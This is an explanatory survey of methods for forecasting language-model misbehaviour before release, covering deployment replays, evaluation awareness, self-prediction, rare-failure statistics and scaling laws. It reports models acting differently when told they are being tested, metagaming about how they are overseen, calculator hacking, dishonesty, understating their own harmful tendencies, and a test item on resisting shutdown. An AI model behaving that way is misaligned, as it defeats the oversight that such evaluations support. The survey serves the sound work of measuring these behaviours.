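Evaluation awareness can also make a forecast wrong. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) gave 20 models 32 versions of a decision about starting a war, varying the chance of success, public support and three kinds of cost. Each model rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100, ten times per version. To measure the effect of a blunt hint, he then repeated the experiment with one extra sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

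Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models. The sentence also changed which factor had the largest effect on the answers, from the chance of success for 17 models to civilian deaths for 12, mainly because the chance of success mattered less. The study was not preregistered, and telling a model that it is in a test is different from leaving it to notice. Still, the result shows that a test can be misleading about both how often a model would choose something and why.

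Williams and colleagues looked for signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. They had a separate copy of the model guess whether each conversation came from a test or from real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as its developers intend) and for metagaming, their term for any reasoning about how others were overseeing or scoring it.

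| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real traffic | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy guesses "test" | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| States that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic | 0.8–76% |

The traditional tests included public programming and mathematics benchmarks as well as tests for scheming and cheating. Obvious features revealed that they were tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". In real traffic, the wrong guesses mostly involved people doing homework or trying out the model's abilities.

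These figures come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations. In an actual forecast, the new model continues conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice the change of style. The measures also can't detect when a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it in its reasoning. The simulation probably beat the challenging prompts because it used a representative sample, while the prompts were a collection of past failures. Lower awareness is a less likely reason, because those prompts also came from real conversations.

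### Simulating a coding agent's tools

A coding agent's past conversations are harder to replay than a chatbot's, which require only the text. The agent may use tools hundreds of times before it answers, reading files, running programs and contacting other computers, and those files and computers have changed by the time of the replay. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would also risk the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

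Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model, GPT-5.4, make up the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. To check realism, they showed another copy of GPT-5.4 pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time.

They then let the simulating model see the original session, search a database of past tool responses and look things up on network services without changing anything. They also gave it a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands. With these additions, the simulated session passed for the real one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart. The researchers had refined the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might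 still see a difference.

When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, OpenAI found that its misbehaviour rates were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The researchers also used the method to predict GPT-5.5's behaviour inside the company, and in the simulation it misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. They don't report how GPT-5.5 then behaved, so the coding results are evidence that the simulation is realistic, but not yet that it predicts a new model's behaviour. Seeing the original session also helps less when the new model takes a different approach, and these differences can grow over a long run.

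OpenAI also used the chat version of the method for GPT-5.5. According to the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), the company had GPT-5.5 respond to recent GPT-5.4 conversations before launch and estimated how often the new model would produce forbidden content.

### A public substitute for private conversations

Outsiders can't repeat the main test because OpenAI made the models, wrote the graders' instructions and holds the traffic. They can, however, try the method on public conversations such as WildChat, which contains about a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues had three newer models each write the last reply in 100,000 of these chats, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

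Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave more, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. That is respectable for conversations at least two years out of date, but a weak basis for choosing between two similar models.

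*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models. WildChat rates had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The replays also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, although nobody was using a model with that fault when WildChat's users wrote their messages.

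The largest errors were in the six misbehaviours most connected with tools and long tasks. This makes sense because about two thirds of the sampled chats had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, and hiding it from the graders raised the average error for the dishonesty categories from 3.6 to 4.0. Forecasts for concealed uncertainty worsened most.

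Public chats allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated test of high-stakes misbehaviour, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. This agreement is suspiciously close, since WildChat contains many everyday questions and Petri uses invented scenarios designed to provoke deception and sabotage. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may mostly be measuring general quality, such as how often a model makes things up or follows instructions badly. They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may rate OpenAI's models too favourably. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

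### Asking the model what it would do

Asking a model how it would behave would take much less work. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this approach with 12 models and nine behavioural tests, covering sycophancy, lying under pressure, misuse of tools and other behaviours. Each test had many conditions. The sycophancy test, for example, measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back, and each condition was a different school or university subject. The researchers asked each model to predict its rate in each condition, then correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

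| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own results in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

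These correlations are useful for ranking the conditions within one test, but they are not comparable with the 0.91 for deployment simulation. Seeing the questions helped, but asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour better than its own answers did. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have learned a general picture of how AI assistants behave and have little special knowledge of their own tendencies.

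Asking models about themselves rather than about AI agents in general did change their predictions on tests where a high rate is harmful. They predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves when they had only a description of the test, and 9 points lower when they saw the questions. A model's assurance that it would never do something is therefore weak evidence, and it errs towards understating harmful behaviour, which is the error that matters most for safety.

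Larger models did not do detectably better, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement. The average behaviour of other models is the best substitute in the table, but it works only where models behave alike. On a test of whether customer-service agents break company rules, where the models differed most, its correlation was −0.09. Accurate self-prediction would have been most useful on this test, but the models' predictions about themselves reached a correlation of only 0.11, even when they were shown the opening of each task.

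Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own measured behaviour. The models became better at predicting the kinds of behaviour in those records, but not other kinds. The fine-tuning also changed how the models behaved, so their new predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

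## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

OpenAI's deployment simulation can't detect misbehaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and a safety test with a few thousand questions can only detect misbehaviour that is much more common. People send the most popular models billions of messages a day, so a failure that no test has recorded may still happen daily.

A test without failures does limit how common they can be. If the model fails on a share $p$ of messages, the chance that $n$ independent messages all pass is $(1-p)^n$. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, looks for the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

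$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of $1-p$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean test of 1 million messages shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3 in a million. That still allows about 3,000 failures in a billion messages, although the true number may be zero.

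Most tests are far smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a study that recorded no misgrading by a version of o4-mini in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the misgrading rate could still be as high as 1 in 930. The rule assumes independent messages from the population of interest, so rewordings of one question count for less than the same number of independent messages.

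Supporting a claim of 99.9% reliability this way takes 3,000 correct answers in a row, and supporting a claim of 99.999% takes 300,000. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues aim to measure the difference between these two levels with fewer samples.

### The chance that one query fails

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model produces the failure when given exactly that query. This is much more informative than a single pass or fail. A model might comply with a dangerous request only once in 1,000 attempts, and a tester who asked once would almost certainly record a pass.

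A model that refuses a harmful request in its most likely answer may still comply if it is sampled many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests in their most likely answers. With 10,000 random answers per request, Llama complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests and Qwen with 63.9%. Some of this may be grading error, because a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce a figure of about 63% even if the model never complied. But the figure for Olmo-3-7B was only 17.9%, which suggests that the judge is usually more accurate than that.

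A few bad queries can account for most of the risk. Suppose a million queries include ten that each have a 10% chance of failure, and the rest each have a chance of one in a billion. The ten bad queries will cause one failure on average, and the other 999,990 together will cause about 0.001. A random test of 1,000 of these queries has about a 1% chance of including any of the ten. So the forecaster needs to estimate how high the worst query's chance of failure is likely to get as the number of queries grows.

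### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Engineers use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate floods larger than any on record. Its central theorem concerns the largest of many independent draws. If the distribution of that maximum, suitably rescaled, approaches a fixed shape as the number of draws grows, the shape must belong to one of three families. These correspond to tails that end at a hard limit, tails that thin out roughly exponentially, and heavier tails that thin out more slowly. Jones and colleagues assume the exponential case, which gives the Gumbel family.

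They apply it to a transformed version of the elicitation probability $p$, which they call the elicitation score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

A riskier query has a higher score, and because the score can take any value, extrapolating it never produces a probability above 1. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, a Gumbel tail means that

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

for high scores, with $a$ negative. The forecaster fits this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of $n$ queries should be roughly the one that only a share $1/n$ of queries exceed, so she sets $S$ to $1/n$ and solves for the score:

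$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

In an invented test of 1,000 queries, the worst query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the tenth-worst has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000. To keep the arithmetic short, we draw the line through only these two points, which gives $a = -5.68$ and $b = -19.52$. For 100,000 queries, $\ln n$ is 11.51, so $\psi_n$ is −1.41 and $p$ is 1.7%.

| Share of queries at least this risky | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
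|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Each test query would fail less than once in a thousand attempts, but the forecast for a larger deployment includes a query that would fail about once in 60.

The forecast depends heavily on a few queries. If the worst test query had an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 1.7% to 0.03%. Fitting all ten points reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

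Ten points are also too few to check the shape of the tail. The shape parameter is zero for a Gumbel tail, positive for a heavy one and negative for a bounded one. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the standard formula for how precisely this parameter can be estimated. With ten observations and a true value of zero, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32. The data could therefore come from any of the three families, so the straight line is mostly an assumption.

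### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used two Claude models and their base versions (the models before safety training). A separate step had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and used them to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. These larger samples, which came from the same generator, stood in for deployment.

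To save computing power, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word within it. They could get this directly from the model's token probabilities. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts and multiple-choice questions in which one answer was misaligned, such as resisting a shutdown.

The paper's baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the test-set scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest. The table converts the paper's average logarithmic errors into multiplicative errors.

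| Forecast | Error, top-ten line | Error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentence: probability for the worst query | 50 | 250 |
| Key word: share of queries above a set probability | 6–7 | 2,000–11,000 |
| Harmful sentence: chance of at least one appearance | 20 | 330 |
| Misaligned answer: probability for the worst system prompt | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned answer: share of system prompts that make it the likelier choice | 11 | 12,500 |

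The method was clearly better than the baseline, but the baseline is weak because it uses typical queries to predict extreme ones. An error of a factor of 50 is also large. In the first row, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. However, most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average error was less than 2 percentage points. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

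In a smaller experiment, closer to what a developer wants to know, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained the key word. The forecast for the worst query had an error of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for a no-change baseline, which assumes that the worst query in deployment will be no worse than the worst in the test. When the worst query went from below 50% in the test to above 50% in deployment, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time. The paper does not report how often the method predicted a crossing that did not happen.

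Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of the chance of at least one failure in simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries. They think the same line could extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked.

### New queries, hidden failures and attackers

The method assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. Even small changes in wording can break this assumption. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewrite. If a wording like that became popular after release, a forecast based on the original questions would be far too low.

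The tail may also change shape beyond the range of the test. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains odd formatting that makes the model fail 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including one, so the ten highest scores will probably come from ordinary queries and the line will look fine. A million queries in deployment would include about 20 with the odd formatting, causing about 18 failures. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows mathematically that the method tends to predict too much risk in typical cases, but too little when the test misses a rare group of queries with a high failure rate. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), which measured the severity of open models' errors, similarly warns that its fitted curves summarise the data but are not calibrated for extrapolation.

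Deliberate attacks also make the forecast unreliable. The queries about dangerous substances simulated attackers who never learned from a refusal. A real attacker can refine whatever nearly worked, which moves the queries towards the tail.

An attacker can gain a lot just by repeating the same request. If every harmful request has a 1% chance of success per attempt, trying each one 100 times will succeed on about 63% of them. If 1% of the requests always work and the rest never do, 100 attempts will still succeed on only 1%. The average success rate on a single attempt is 1% in both cases, so forecasting the effect of retries also requires estimating how much the success rate varies between requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0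 and 1.

### Oversampling failures and correcting for it

Another approach is to make failures common in the test and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. Suppose that one message in 100,000 is of a risky kind, and the model fails on 20% of those and on no others. A tester builds a sample of 1,000 messages, half of them risky, and sees 100 failures. The raw failure rate of 10% is badly biased, because risky messages are 50,000 times as common in the sample as in real use. She therefore counts each failure as 1/50,000, which gives

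$$\frac{100}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{50{,}000} = 0.000002,$$

or 2 in a million, the correct rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 messages to see a single failure.

Each failure $x$ gets the weight $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is its probability in real use and $q(x)$ is its probability in the altered sample. The weighted estimate is correct on average as long as the altered sample can include every kind of failure. But if one kind almost never appears in the sample, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error.

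In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared importance sampling with methods that extrapolate from a model's internal activations. They tested three tiny models, using a chosen output token as a stand-in for a failure. They ran about 4 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and then allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling was more accurate than the extrapolation methods.

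Wu and Hilton still want better versions of the activation methods, because importance sampling depends on finding inputs that fail. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. Importance sampling would face the same difficulty with a model that misbehaved only on a signal testers could not find.

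Angell and colleagues kept the questions the same and pushed the model's activations in a direction that makes harmful answers more likely. They then collected answers and weighted each one down by how much less likely the normal model was to write it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, they could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. Some of their estimates are far smaller, down to 5 in a trillion, which is too small to confirm with the 10,000 ordinary answers they collected per query.

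Reichherzer and colleagues combine importance sampling with extrapolation. In one example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write a secure comparison of two secret codes. Two thousand attempts typically showed no failures either before or after fine-tuning, so a tester couldn't tell whether the training had helped. They calculated how fine-tuning had changed the probability of each token and applied that change in reverse, going past the original model until failures became common. At the level they chose, 124 of 1,024 answers failed. They then estimated how quickly the failure rate falls as the reversal weakens, and extrapolated to the failure rate of the fine-tuned model.

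For 37 of 41 such targets, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling, for rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Reweighting alone was more accurate for short pieces of code, where failures took a single form. Its estimates were sometimes far off for longer functions, which can fail in several ways, because the altered model did not always reproduce all of them. Both methods need access to the models' token probabilities, and each estimate applies only to the prompts tested.

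### Checks against real use

A tester who can see only a model's replies can work towards rare failures in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) find the prompts that cause, for example, the worst 10% of replies, then generate variations on those prompts and find the worst 10% again. Three such stages reach the worst 0.1%. The researchers used this method to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4, produce extremely long answers, with as few as 200 replies. But their prompts were artificial strings of tokens, and the estimates changed a lot depending on how they generated the prompts. They say the results should not be read as rates in real use.

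Angell and colleagues used 30% of their rewritten questions to predict the worst elicitation probability in the held-out 70%, and the predictions were close. This is an easy test, because the second group was only about twice as large as the first, and a random split would put versions of the same question in both groups.

None of these studies compared a forecast of rare failures with what happened after a release. Williams and colleagues did compare forecasts with real traffic, but only for failures common enough to count directly. A developer with the necessary access could combine the two methods by estimating elicitation probabilities on a few thousand replayed conversations, fitting the tail of their distribution, registering a forecast for the next 100 million messages and then counting the failures. The count would need an extremely accurate grader, since one that wrongly flagged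 a single message in 100,000 would add 1,000 false positives.

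## Predicting a large model from small ones

Before an expensive training run, a developer has no model to test, so it has to predict the planned model's results by training much smaller models with the same method, measuring how their results improve with size, and extending the trend.

### The loss and its floor

The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, follows the most regular trend. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.76 means the right token typically got a probability of about 6%, and a loss of 2.00 means about 14%.

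A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the resources used in training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses

$$L(C) = aC^b + c,$$

where $C$ is the training compute and $b$ is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant $c$ is a floor. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so some loss remains however large the model is.

Suppose a developer trains three small models, the second with 10 times the compute of the first and the third with 100 times. Their losses are 3.50, 3.09 and 2.76, which fit $L = aC^b + c$ with $a = 2$, $b = -0.1$ and $c = 1.5$, where $L$ is loss and $C$ is compute as a multiple of the smallest model's. The planned model will use 10,000 times as much compute as the largest of the three, so $C$ is 1,000,000. Since $1{,}000{,}000^{-0.1}$ is about 0.25, the forecast loss is $2 \times 0.25 + 1.5$, or 2.00.

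The weak point of this forecast is the floor. None of the small models comes near it, so the developer has to infer it from a slight bend in the curve. Two other floors fit the same three models almost as well:

| Compute | Floor of 1.2 | Floor of 1.5 | Floor of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 3.10 | 3.09 | 3.08 |
| 100 | 2.76 | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.92 | 2.00 | 2.11 |

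On the middle curve, the difference between 1.92 and 2.11 corresponds to about a 40-fold difference in compute.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, encountered this problem with real models. They fitted the law several times, each time to a different sample of 128 runs at sizes from 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data, but their floors varied widely. This affected their choice between two model designs. The design that did worse in their experiments appeared to overtake the other at some size beyond those they tested if each design had its own floor, but never did if they assumed a shared floor. They chose the design that did better near the data and was easier to train.

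The researchers also found that a scaling law can be hidden if the small models are badly tuned. Before training, a developer chooses settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights. With only 4 combinations of settings per model size, the researchers saw no law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Smaller models are more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. So when small models don't follow a trend, the developer may not have tried enough settings.

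### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss by fitting a scaling law to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. It made the forecast shortly after training began, without using partial results, and measured the loss on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI reports that the forecast was highly accurate, but shows this in a graph without giving a figure for the error.

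It also forecast a task score, the pass rate on the programming problems in HumanEval, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula was

$$-\text{average}\,[\ln(\text{pass rate})] = \alpha C^{-k},$$

where the average is over problems and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. Taking logarithms gives credit for early progress. A model that goes from solving a problem once in 1,000 attempts to once in 100 improves by as much, on this measure, as one that goes from once in 10 attempts to every time.

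The method requires every small model to solve each problem at least occasionally. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It registered its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training. The published graph shows a very close match between forecast and result for the third-easiest group. OpenAI says the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

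This is impressive for a forecast across a factor of 1,000, and OpenAI committed to it before the outcome existed. But it covers only one model, one kind of task, and problems that much weaker models could already sometimes solve. The 15 problems OpenAI left out would matter more to someone worried about a dangerous new ability.

OpenAI's example of a task where performance was hard to predict is Hindsight Neglect. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Earlier models got worse at this as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

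### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Task scores are harder to predict than loss, partly because loss averages over many tokens, while success on a task may depend on only a few. A model can get better at predicting text in general without getting better at a particular task. If all the small models score no better than guessing, their scores show no trend that could be used to predict the large model's score.

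In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of three-digit addition and similar arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, as did Google's LaMDA models with fewer than 68 billion. Scores rose sharply once the models reached those sizes.

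Scores that stay flat as models grow are easy to misread. Even the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could not reliably tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same basic design but 540 billion parameters, and it did better than guessing.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the scoring method can create the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability $p^{10}$. The same arithmetic makes a long agent task much harder than a short one.

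| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

In a hypothetical series of four models of increasing size, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the start, while the share of correct answers begins near zero and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would probably score zero, and a tester would conclude that it couldn't do the task at all.

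Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jump turned into a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Many of the claimed cases came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified there appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to a score based on the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

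### What the choice of metric leaves unexplained

The reply explains why a score jumps, but it can't be used to predict when the next jump will come. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss on the correct answers was improving while the task score was still flat, but they pointed out that this did not let them predict the size at which the score would rise. To predict that size, a forecaster needs to know how partial progress turns into success. The formula is simple when success means getting ten independent tokens right, but nobody has one for writing a working program.

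The strict score is often the one that matters. A program that breaks into a computer either works or doesn't, so a smooth curve of token errors is useful to a security team only if it helps them predict when models will write a program that works.

Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models on two multiple-choice tests, C-Eval and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The models' accuracy improved only once their loss had dropped below a certain level, and two continuous measures of the right answer's probability showed the same turning point.

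Chance in training may account for some of the jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed, which sets their starting weights and the order of their training data. On an addition task, the results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average, even under a continuous measure. That measure is still demanding, because it depends on the worst token in each answer. But if large models behave like this too, the best possible forecast for a single training run is a probability that it will land in the better cluster.

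Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about most of the arithmetic and word puzzles that started the dispute. Their argument is also a good reason to look, as OpenAI did for HumanEval, for a measure that gives partial credit before declaring an ability unpredictable. But it doesn't justify assuming that such a measure will always reveal a trend.

### Choosing training data with small models

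Developers often use small models for the more modest purpose of choosing between options for a large one. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tested whether small models can be used to predict which training data will produce the best large model. The researchers trained 1,050 models, using 25 collections of text, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds.

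For each of the 300 possible pairs of collections, they then checked whether the collection that gave the better small model also gave the better model with 1 billion parameters. They judged the large models by their average score on ten multiple-choice tests across the three seeds. Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better collection in about 80% of pairs, whereas guessing would be right in 50%.

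Ranking the collections at one small size is a kind of no-change forecast, because it assumes that the order will stay the same. Scaling laws can predict that one collection will overtake another as models grow, but none of the eight ways the researchers tried of fitting them made better decisions than the simple ranking for the same amount of compute. Most of the eight first predicted the loss from compute and then the score from the loss. The ability to predict changes in order seems to have improved decisions no more than the extra error it introduced worsened them.

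The success rate varied a lot between tests. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target gave useful rankings. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only useful rankings came from partly trained versions of the target models. Magnusson and colleagues found that small models give better rankings on tests where a collection's score varies little from seed to seed or where the scores of different collections are far apart.

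Changing the metric sometimes helped. Small models solve almost no programming problems, so their pass rates on HumanEval and a similar test were useless for choosing data. When the researchers instead used the probability that a small model assigned to a correct program, about 80% of the choices were right. The same change did not help on two mathematics tests. The choice of continuous measure also mattered. On several tests, measures that penalised the model for giving probability to wrong answers were no better than accuracy for small models.

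The largest models in these results took about 44 times as much compute as those with 150 million parameters, a much smaller increase than the 1,000 or 10,000 times in the GPT-4 forecasts. Even these largest models are tiny by current standards. A ranking is also easier to predict than a score. A developer may learn that one collection is better for programming without learning whether the large model will be able to program.

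### How often task scores follow a smooth curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, used results from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, which had tested models on 46 tasks. They checked whether each task's score improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. It did for 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, the scores got worse, went up and down, jumped, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend.

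The 39% figure is specific to those models and tests. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with a second study and found that some patterns changed. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. One difference was that the first study offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in the second study, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A wider range might therefore make some of the 28 irregular tasks look regular. It might also make regular tasks look irregular, as happened with Hindsight Neglect when GPT-4 arrived.

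Even the text used to measure the loss can affect the result. For one question-answering task, the researchers compared models trained on two collections of web text. Which collection looked better depended on whether they measured the loss on ordinary web pages or on computer code.

The 2026 experiments by Lourie and colleagues rely on the idea that models trained on the same data and with the same loss have roughly the same abilities, even if their size or design differs. Equal losses don't imply equal abilities once the data change, so the researchers recommend their method for improving a model on fixed data but not for choosing the data. This is a serious limitation for forecasting because developers usually change their training data from one model to the next, so even an almost perfect forecast of the next model's loss could be of little use for predicting its abilities.

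*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network, trained on the training histories of public models, that predicts a model's later scores from its scores so far and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard scaling law. How useful this is depends on how much the scores changed, since predicting no change would also give a small error on a task where the scores barely moved.

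Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate what the better models achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute. They estimated that a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations could score 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on difficult mathematics problems. These scores are reasonable targets for a developer with that budget, but a particular model may fall short of them. The attainable scores can also change as training methods improve, and forecasts based on release dates or capability indices have the same problem.

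### Fine-tuning as an early look

Fine-tuning can provide a signal from models that still score at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that when they trained models on examples of a task, the jump in scores appeared in weaker models than it did without fine-tuning. With more examples, it appeared in even weaker models. They measured how the number of examples affected where the jump occurred, then extrapolated down to the handful that a user might put in a prompt, to forecast when models will be able to do the task without fine-tuning.

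They tested this on four tasks, including MMLU and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems). They made the forecasts using partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, which scored roughly at chance, and checked them against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the jump happened within 0.1 of the predicted loss.

| Task | How far ahead the method worked (ratio of compute) |
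|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 |

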